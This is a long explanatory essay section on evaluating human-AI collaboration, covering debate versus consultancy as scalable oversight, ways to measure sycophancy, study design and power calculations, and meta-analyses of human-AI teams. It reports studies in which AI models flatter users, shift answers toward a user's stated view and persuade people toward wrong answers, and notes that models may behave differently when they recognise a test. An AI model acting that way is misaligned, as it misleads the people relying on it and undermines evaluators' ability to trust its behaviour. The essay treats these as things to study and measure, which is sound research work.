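An analysis of wrong verdicts found that either the AI or the judge could be at fault. In debates, the most common cause was a weak argument from the AI defending the right answer. In consultancy, it was the judge's failure to draw out key quotations from an AI defending the wrong answer.

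The researchers caution that their results depend on verified quotations, because without them a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct. A factory would need an equivalent, such as links from each claim to the production records.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models in place of human judges and extended the comparison to nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But judges clearly did better with debate than alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, debate helped little or not at all. Judges did best when they could read the text themselves, which suggests giving the plant manager the measurements as well as the arguments about them.

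### Judges who already have an opinion

Human judges may already have opinions about the subject of a debate. A plant manager may distrust the supplier, for example, whereas few people have opinions about a science-fiction story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). The participants judged whether specific claims were true, with help from copies of GPT-4o that cited sources. A general belief doesn't settle such claims, since someone who rightly thinks that masks work may still misjudge how cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

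In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological developments and recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about them. Each person judged only one case, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments.

| Study | Subject | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
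|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Unseen stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 61% before consultancy, 63% before debate | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar technology | 51% before consultancy, 41% before debate | 49% | 58% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage came mostly from people with mainstream views, who were right 71% of the time after debate and 56% after consultancy. They changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. For sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

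Debate also improved confidence, though less than it first appears. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues report Brier scores, for which lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Here N is the number of verdicts, c is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong verdict given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and a right one adds 0.01. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Always claiming 50% confidence, which is uninformative, would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after debate and were far too sure of themselves after consultancy.

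The result from Carro and colleagues is also weaker than the rise from 41% to 58% suggests. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy. The 95% confidence interval around the final 58% for debate runs from about 47% to 68%, so these judges may have done no better than chance. They also started below 50%, and if many first answers were guesses, accuracy would have moved back towards 50% without any help. A rough test of the final gap between debate and consultancy gives a p-value of about 0.24.

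Combining judges' verdicts looks more promising. When the researchers combined individual verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the case afterwards did not improve accuracy further. A factory could therefore ask several managers to vote separately before they talk.

Replacing the managers with an AI judge would be risky. In the same study, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Stronger advocates may also make the Judge's task harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate outperformed three other ways of supervising an AI, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI became more capable.

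All of these experiments were about supervising AI, and their main results concern verdicts and confidence. They don't show whether debate helps people give better reasons. Each question also had two options and one right answer, but the factory's defects may come from both the parts and the camera. Two partisans might each defend one cause and never suggest that both contribute.

### An easy baseline

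Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

The detailed results of the COVID-19 study allow a fairer comparison. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If those rates stayed the same for any consultant, one that was right a fraction s of the time would leave judges with an accuracy of

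0.84s + 0.37(1 − s)

This reaches debate's 70% when s is about 0.70, so a consultant that was right more often would beat debate. The true break-even point could be higher, because an AI that chooses its own answers will tend to be wrong on the hardest questions, where a judge is also least likely to notice the error.

With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, the formula gives a judge accuracy of 79%, while a judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would score 90%. Always deferring would be the best policy if accuracy were the only aim, but a judge who does so will never catch the other 10%, which may include the most serious mistakes.

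Debate seems to help with those mistakes. Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. When a second AI argued against that choice, judges were much better at spotting a wrong answer but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong, as the reliance ratios do for an AI that supplies evidence.

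*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use is closer to consultancy than to debate, since a person questions one model and decides whether to accept its answer. People might learn over time which models to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this by having people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for assigned answers.

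When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed an AI that had always been right in 67% of cases and one that had always been wrong in 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success. A plant manager may wait months to find out whether a decision was right, so experience alone is unlikely to protect them much.

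### Measures for decisions about values

If replacing the supplier would delay orders, the manager has to choose between late orders and some bad parts. That choice has no agreed correct answer, but an evaluator can still measure how well the Advocate presented it, using expert rubrics for moral reasoning or three other measures that rely on the people involved.

The first is coverage of the affected parties' concerns. Suppose interviewers collect three concerns each from customers, assembly workers, the sales team and the supplier. The AI's brief lists ten concerns, eight of which match concerns from the interviews: three from customers, three from sales, two from the supplier and none from the workers, who worry about injuries from forcing bad parts into place. Overall coverage is 8/12, or 67%, but coverage for the workers is zero, so the evaluator should report each group separately.

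The evaluator should also report how many of the brief's concerns are real, which is 8 of 10 in this case. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can look more pluralistic by generating more views, including unsupported ones. A neutral tone is not a substitute for covering more viewpoints. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

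A brief can also mention a concern without representing it well. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 60-question benchmark that groups people by opinion and averages each group's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well a response represents them. A language model predicts these ratings. The researchers changed the model's instructions to ask whether a response included a person's perspective instead of whether that person would feel represented. A brief that said only "some workers have safety concerns" might count as including the workers' perspective without making them feel represented.

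Another measure is whether the decision stays the same when the sides appear in a different order. In AI debates on subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found a significant bias towards the second speaker when the two took turns. A manager who reads the same brief twice will remember the first reading, so the evaluator has to show different orders to different people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in how often people drop the supplier, the evaluator needs about 390 people for each order. It is much easier to ask the AI for the brief many times with the options swapped and check whether the content changes.

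The remaining measure is whether each side accepts the summary of its own view. The closest evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts a group statement from people's opinions and revises it after they criticise it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the machine found common ground better than human mediators did, and that the revised statements won more approval. But people may approve a group statement because it is vague, so an evaluator of the factory's AI should ask each side, the workers and the sales team, whether the brief contains its strongest reason.

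| Measure | What it can reveal | How a poor brief could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by group | A party that the AI left out | It mentions every concern but explains none of them well |
| Stability under reordering | Decisions that depend on presentation | It leaves out the workers in every version |
| Acceptance of summaries | Distorted or feeble versions of a view | It satisfies the groups consulted and ignores the rest |

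People may welcome an Advocate that argues against them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people chose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. Their most common choice, at 40%, was the adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. The researchers inferred which option that was from a questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation. More participants rejected all three advisers when the AI would act for them (38%) than when it would only give advice (12%).

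### Whose views enter the record

All three measures depend on whom the evaluator asks. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that affected communities should help shape the reasoning from the start by deciding which consequences to consider and which points of view to include. If the workers see the brief only after the AI has framed the decision as a choice between late orders and bad parts, they can correct their own entry but may struggle to add injuries as a third concern.

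Collecting views from existing material is easier but leaves people out. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that extracts opinions from crowd discussions, so it can't include the views of people who didn't join in. Using AI to collect views can also leave people out. In a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), people were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI performed tasks such as moderation. If a chatbot interviews the factory's workers, those who distrust AI may be missing from the record.

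AI can't reliably fill these gaps by simulating the missing people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the survey records of real participants in a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The agents failed to reproduce the participants' starting opinions or how those opinions changed.

A deeper objection is that no procedure can settle which values are right, because choosing a procedure already involves values. After the Habermas Machine processed people's criticisms, it gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. Whether that is a fault depends on what is at stake. If ten workers risk injury and two hundred customers face a delay, it might be wrong to give each person equal weight. Someone also has to make a moral judgement about which views are defensible enough to include.

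These measures are still useful, though the objection limits what they can show. People who disagree about the decision can still agree that the AI left out the workers or misstated the sales team's case. They can also hold the manager to the reasons given. If the manager reads a complete and fair brief and knowingly ships bad parts, the Advocate has done its job, and anyone who objects has to take it up with the manager.

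## Running a study of the whole collaboration

A company deciding how its staff should use an AI needs to know whether an analyst and an AI do better together than either would alone, and whether showing the analyst the AI's reasoning elements helps. One randomised study can address both questions.

### Four arms and one planted fault per case

Suppose each case is a folder of records with a memo in which a colleague recommends a course of action. The evaluator has planted one fault in the colleague's reasoning. The company randomly assigns analysts to three of the study's four arms and runs the AI by itself for the other:

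- Person alone: the analyst works without the AI.
- AI alone: the AI reviews the folder and makes the decision.
- Answers only: the analyst sees the AI's recommendation but none of its reasoning.
- Elements shown: the analyst also sees the AI's eight elements, can correct any of them, and gets a revised recommendation.

Because the mistake is in the colleague's memo, every arm of the study gets the same problem and the evaluator doesn't have to tamper with the AI. If the AI accepts the mistake, the evaluator can see whether the analyst catches it.

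| Element | What the colleague gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Tries to lower reported injuries, when the plant wants fewer injuries |
| Question at issue | Asks which pump is cheapest, when the plant needs to know whether to replace one |
| Information | Uses last year's prices |
| Concepts | Counts every late delivery as a lost order |
| Assumptions | Takes for granted that a new camera didn't affect the defect rate |
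| Inferences | Blames the night shift for making most of the bad parts, though it makes most of the parts |
| Implications | Recommends a cheaper glue without mentioning that it softens near the oven |
| Point of view | Weighs a solvent's cost to the plant but not the risk to the cleaners who handle it |

Each analyst gets ten faulty memos, one for each element plus a second each for assumptions and inferences, which people often confuse with each other. A few sound memos are also necessary, because otherwise an analyst who objected to everything would get a perfect score. The evaluator should pilot the cases and drop those that everyone solves, but should not pick cases because the AI fails them, since that would make the AI look worse than it is.

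The study measures three outcomes. Detection means describing the fault under any label, so an analyst who lists the camera under missing information still gets credit. Repair means replacing the faulty element and changing whatever depended on it. In the camera case, the analyst would have both cameras inspect the same parts before blaming the supplier. The third outcome is how well the analyst handles new cases a week later without the AI.

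The last two arms differ in whether the analyst can see the elements and whether the analyst can edit them. A company that wants to know which of these helps would need a fifth arm where the analyst can see the elements but not edit them.

### Recording views before the AI speaks

Each analyst should give a decision, a confidence level and reasons before seeing anything from the AI. Even a very short record is useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked people which of two directions they were leaning before each of ten decisions. Among people who then got no AI advice, the leaning predicted the final choice in 29 of the study's 30 tasks.

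A full form gives the evaluator more to compare, but asking analysts for their reasons can change how they reason. Analysts in all three human arms should therefore fill in the same form, and those working alone should get a second look at the case. Otherwise, the evaluator will credit the AI with improvements that came from thinking twice. The evaluator could also ask a random half of each arm for only a decision and a confidence level. If the analysts who fill in the full form find more faults, the form itself is helping.

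### How many people the study needs

Suppose analysts who see only answers detect 40% of the faults, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 60% when the elements are shown. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, the number of independent cases needed in each arm is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The study needs about 97 cases per arm.

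But ten cases from one analyst are not independent, because a careful analyst tends to do well on all of them. If each person handles m cases and the correlation between a person's results is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many cases. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, that is 2.8 times as many, or about 272 cases per arm. The company therefore needs 28 analysts in each human arm, 84 in total.

This is enough to compare overall detection but not detection of single elements. Each analyst sees only one memo with a faulty purpose, for example, so 28 analysts per arm provide only 28 such cases. The study could then reliably detect a rise from 40% only if it reached at least about 76%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% for one element would take 97 analysts per arm, or about 159 if the company tests all eight elements and divides the significance level by eight to limit false positives.

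The cases are a sample too, and if everyone gets the same ten folders, the result may depend on those folders. It would be better to write several versions for each element and give each analyst a random one. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) reused the same questions under several conditions, with a statistical model that allowed some questions to be harder than others. The company's analysis should likewise allow for differences among both cases and analysts.

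### Coding roles turn by turn

In a longer session, the analyst and the AI won't keep to one role pair. Dasgupta and colleagues expect partners to move between pairs repeatedly. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies, also describes roles as changing during the work.

A workable unit is one exchange, consisting of the person's message and the AI's reply. Coders label the person's role by what the message asks for and the AI's role by what the reply does. They should label the two separately, without assuming that they match:

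| Exchange | The analyst | Her role | The AI | Its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what might have raised the defect rate | Explorer | Lists the supplier, the camera and a worn machine | Guide |
| 2 | Asks how many bad parts the old camera missed | Investigator | Finds the inspection records | Informant |
| 3 | Explains that smudges aren't defects | Teacher | Recounts the defects without them | Student |
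| 4 | Asks what else could explain the rise | Explorer | Argues for dropping the supplier | Advocate |
| 5 | Asks for the case on each side | Judge | Sets out both | Advocate |

The analyst switches roles four times. In exchange 4, she is still looking for explanations, but the AI is already arguing for a decision. A single score for the whole transcript could easily miss this mismatch, because the AI's argument might be sound. Coders also need a label for exchanges that fit no role, and the evaluator should use kappa to check the coders' agreement before counting switches. The evaluator can then score each stretch of the session by the criteria for its role.

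In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) made roles explicit, so they did not need coders. On each turn of a chess game, 21 players chose either to pick the type of piece and let the AI pick the move, or the reverse. Together they made over 1,100 decisions to stay in a role or switch. Players mostly stayed, and their moves tended to be weaker after a switch. Switching may have disrupted their thinking, but they may also have switched because the position had become difficult. An evaluator who sees more mistakes after a switch should therefore check whether the task also got harder then.

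### The path of a collaboration

Role labels don't show whether the work is progressing. In *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026) picture a collaboration as a path across a disk, with the problem at the centre and the possible solutions on the rim. Distance from the centre represents progress, and direction represents the kind of solution the partners are heading for. The partners can advance, branch into alternatives or backtrack.

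The framework divides alignment into three levels. Partners have contextual alignment when they understand each other, radial alignment when they agree on what counts as progress, and angular alignment when they favour the same route. In the factory, the analyst and the AI might have all three and go straight to blaming the supplier. A pair that disagreed about the route might go back and consider the camera. The paper therefore warns against treating backtracking as failure, and calls for measures that cover the outcome, the efficiency and the shape of the path together.

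This is useful advice, but the paper has no experiment, and one of its arguments doesn't work. It infers that process and outcome are independent partly because distance and direction are independent coordinates on a disk. But two quantities can be plotted on independent coordinates and still be related in practice. We would need data to find out whether teams that backtrack more reach better or worse solutions, and either might well be true.

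Progress is also hard to score during the work, since nobody knows how far away the solution is. Branches and backtracks are easier to count. For each one, the evaluator could record who proposed it, which element prompted it and whether the other party took it up. If the AI raised ten alternatives and the analyst raised six, but the pair pursued only the AI's, the analyst had little influence on the path even if she agreed with every step.

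### When both partners adapt

The best-known claim that mutual adaptation improves results warrants considerable caution. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) had an AI move through an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The AI saw only the squares around it, while a partner who saw the whole map guided it with short messages. They reached the goal in 85.5% of episodes when both could adapt, compared with 70.3% when only the AI could. A measure of mutual adaptation rose from 27.2% to 89.6%.

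The partner was a second neural network trained to stand in for a person. The comparison also removed several components at once, including the learned messages and an instructor that gave guidance, so it can't show how much mutual adaptation contributed. Part of the large rise in adaptation comes from the study's design, because the baseline fixed the partner's behaviour.

The appendix reports 15 variants of the system, most of which change a single setting, such as the size of the message code. These variants succeeded in only 3% to 16% of episodes, and the paper doesn't explain why they did so much worse than the main system. The experiment is therefore weak evidence even about neural networks.

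The company's study can borrow an idea from Li and Song, who set a budget for how far each partner may drift from its starting behaviour and penalised changes beyond it. Nobody can impose such a budget on an analyst, but the study can measure drift on both sides by comparing the form she fills in for the first case with the one for the last, and doing the same for the AI. This can show whether adaptation is one-sided, with the analyst adopting the AI's habits while the AI adopts none of hers.

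### Agreement that comes from flattery

An AI can also match a person's reasoning by copying it. A sycophantic AI, which tends to agree with users or flatter them regardless of the evidence, would score very well on any measure of similarity because it would share whatever assumption the analyst brought to the conversation.

The evaluator can test for this by giving the same AI to users with opposite assumptions. One user writes "I'm certain the camera made no difference", another writes "I'm certain the camera made a difference", and their messages are otherwise identical. If the AI's own assumption changes to match the user's, the evaluator learns nothing from its agreement.

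Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn this into a score:

S = log₁₀[(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)]

Here P₊ is how often the model gives a chosen answer when the user leans towards it, P₋ is how often it does when the user leans away, and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the user's leaning has no effect. If the AI assumes the camera made no difference in 90% of runs with the first message and 30% with the second, S is log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48.

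The score depends on which answer the evaluator chooses. In the same runs, the AI assumes that the camera made a difference 70% of the time when the user says it did and 10% when the user says it didn't, which gives log₁₀ 7, or 0.85. The formula also works poorly when P₋ is close to zero. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition, which is near the maximum that the constant allows and is therefore a poor measure of the size of the effect. The plain difference between the two rates is a better measure for the factory because it is 60 percentage points whichever answer the evaluator chooses.

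The general result doesn't depend on these details. Across six models and three sets of questions without agreed answers, models mostly moved towards the user. On moral dilemmas, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped inconsistently and made some worse. Having them first consider the opposite assumption brought most scores close to zero.

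An AI that ignored its users completely would also score zero, so the evaluator should add a version in which the user supplies evidence, such as a test of both cameras on the same parts. A good AI should change its assumption in response to the test but not to the user's certainty.

Bhalla and Gligorić's models gave one-word answers. Islam and colleagues took image questions that five models had answered correctly, had a user assert a wrong answer, and labelled sycophancy separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. The two labels nearly always matched. For questions on which a model had given in to every kind of pressure, the researchers restored its original reasoning and asked only for a final answer. This recovered the correct answer in 79.2% of cases in mathematics but 31.4% in pathology. In pathology, then, the user's claim often swayed the answer even after sound reasoning.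 The mathematics result may be partly due to models copying the answer, if the restored reasoning already stated it.

Another version of the test has each party to a dispute describe it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gave models 1,000 conflicts, each from both sides. DeepSeek told both parties that they weren't at fault in 82.3% of conflicts through its developer interface and 43% through its consumer interface. On the study's other measures, consumer interfaces were generally more sycophantic. Because results differ by interface, the company should test the version its analysts will use.

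Coders who look only for open agreement will miss some sycophancy. The label set in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also includes leaving out an uncomfortable concern, matching the user's level of certainty, and hinting at agreement in wording that seems balanced. An AI that never mentions the camera to an analyst who dislikes the supplier might be leaving out an uncomfortable concern. But coders shouldn't count warmth as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) finds that an existing benchmark makes this mistake. "I can see why you suspect the supplier" is harmless if the AI then brings up the camera.

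A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Pairs of messages that differ in one blunt sentence could look artificial, so the evaluator should build the pairs from real conversations and check whether the model behaves similarly in ordinary use.

### Whether the person's view changed

The evaluator also needs to know whether the analyst's own view changed. The analyst should record it again after the conversation, in a survey that the AI can't see, because people may go along with a partner without being convinced.

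| AI's assumption, with opposite users | Analyst's private view | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Already matched the AI's | Independent agreement |
| Stays the same | Moves towards the AI's | Learning or persuasion |
| Follows the user | Stays the same | Flattery without much effect |
| Follows the user | Becomes more confident | Flattery that strengthens a belief |

To separate learning from persuasion, the evaluator can check whether analysts move towards the AI mainly when it is right.

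People can become more confident in a hypothesis even if nothing the AI tells them is false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people's confidence rose after a standard chatbot gave them evidence that fitted their hypothesis. A check of whether each step is sound could pass all of that evidence, because the problem is how the AI selected it.

Satisfaction ratings won't reveal the problem either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, versus 59.6% for the version without special instructions. Yet people who discussed policy questions with the more accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying. The versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but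 with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Other experiments give mixed evidence about whether sycophancy does harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted sycophantic advice more, and that it made them less willing to repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investments and donations. Their standard AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no AI.

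Different comparison groups probably explain much of the conflict. The 2025 study compared a sycophantic AI with a non-sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with none. A sycophantic AI can be worse than a more candid one and still better than no AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a version with extra sycophancy brought people together less than the standard one did, but didn't leave them significantly further apart than having no AI did.

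People moving closer together isn't necessarily good, since an AI that persuaded everyone of the same mistake would have that effect. Accuracy did rise by 0.12 standard deviations on the tasks with correct answers, which suggests that the advice was informative. The company can make the same check in its study, which includes known faults and an arm without AI.

### Beating the better partner

Showing the elements might raise detection from 40% to 60% when the AI alone would detect 70%. This pattern is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone.

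Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, but the result closely matches the earlier one.

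An example from the 2024 review shows how much depends on who is stronger. In one set of experiments with the same interface, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

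A better process may not be enough to make analysts more accurate than the AI alone. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases. Analysts who see only its answers keep 80% of the right ones and correct 20% of the wrong ones, so they are right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Analysts who see the elements keep 90% and correct 35%, so they are right in 79% of cases. They are better at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, but still slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

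If the AI is right a fraction a of the time, the team beats it only if

(share of wrong answers corrected) / (share of right answers spoiled) > a / (1 − a)

The ratio has to exceed 4 when the AI is right 80% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. A team will find it harder to beat a more accurate AI unless people get much better at telling which answers are wrong.

Dividing the work may help more than having the analyst review everything. In the 2026 analysis, teams whose members handled different parts of a task compared more favorably with the stronger partner working alone, though these comparisons were exploratory. In the factory, the AI might search the production records while the analyst tests the cameras.

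The comparison slightly favours working alone, because researchers pick the better partner after seeing the results. If a person and an AI were equally good and each average came from 50 independent results, the higher average would overstate their true ability by about 0.08 standard deviations. This bias is too small to explain the shortfall of 0.35, but the company can avoid it by using the pilot to identify the stronger partner.

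Even if the AI alone does better than the analysts and the AI together, the company may need to keep its analysts. The 2024 review notes that full automation may be unacceptable for legal, ethical or safety reasons. In that case, the relevant comparison is between different ways for the analysts and the AI to work together.

### A profile by element and role

In 2018, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, found no agreed set of measures for such teams, and sorted existing ones into separate groups for the human, the machine and the team. A single score would be easier to report, but it could hide the result that matters most. Suppose the rise from 40% to 60% breaks down like this:

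| Fault in | Answers only | Elements shown |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 30% | 60% |
| Question at issue | 40% | 70% |
| Information | 60% | 90% |
| Concepts | 30% | 60% |
| Assumptions (two cases) | 30% | 35% |
| Inferences (two cases) | 50% | 80% |
| Implications | 50% | 70% |
| Point of view | 30% | 20% |

The elements help a great deal with information and inferences but barely with assumptions, perhaps because the AI lists only the assumptions it has identified. Analysts also become worse at noticing whose interests the colleague left out. A company that saw only the 60% figure might adopt the form and stop looking for faulty assumptions and omitted interests.

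The same applies to roles. An AI that is an excellent Informant but a poor Guide could have a respectable average, yet the company would do better to use it only when its analysts already have a specific question. The company could base that decision on a profile of scores for each role, since a total would only help it choose between using the AI everywhere and not using it at all.

The main drawback is that a profile contains many numbers, and some will look important by chance. The company should name overall detection as its main outcome before the study starts, and treat surprising rows as hypotheses to test. With 28 analysts per arm, a fall from 30% to 20% on point of view is a difference of about three people.
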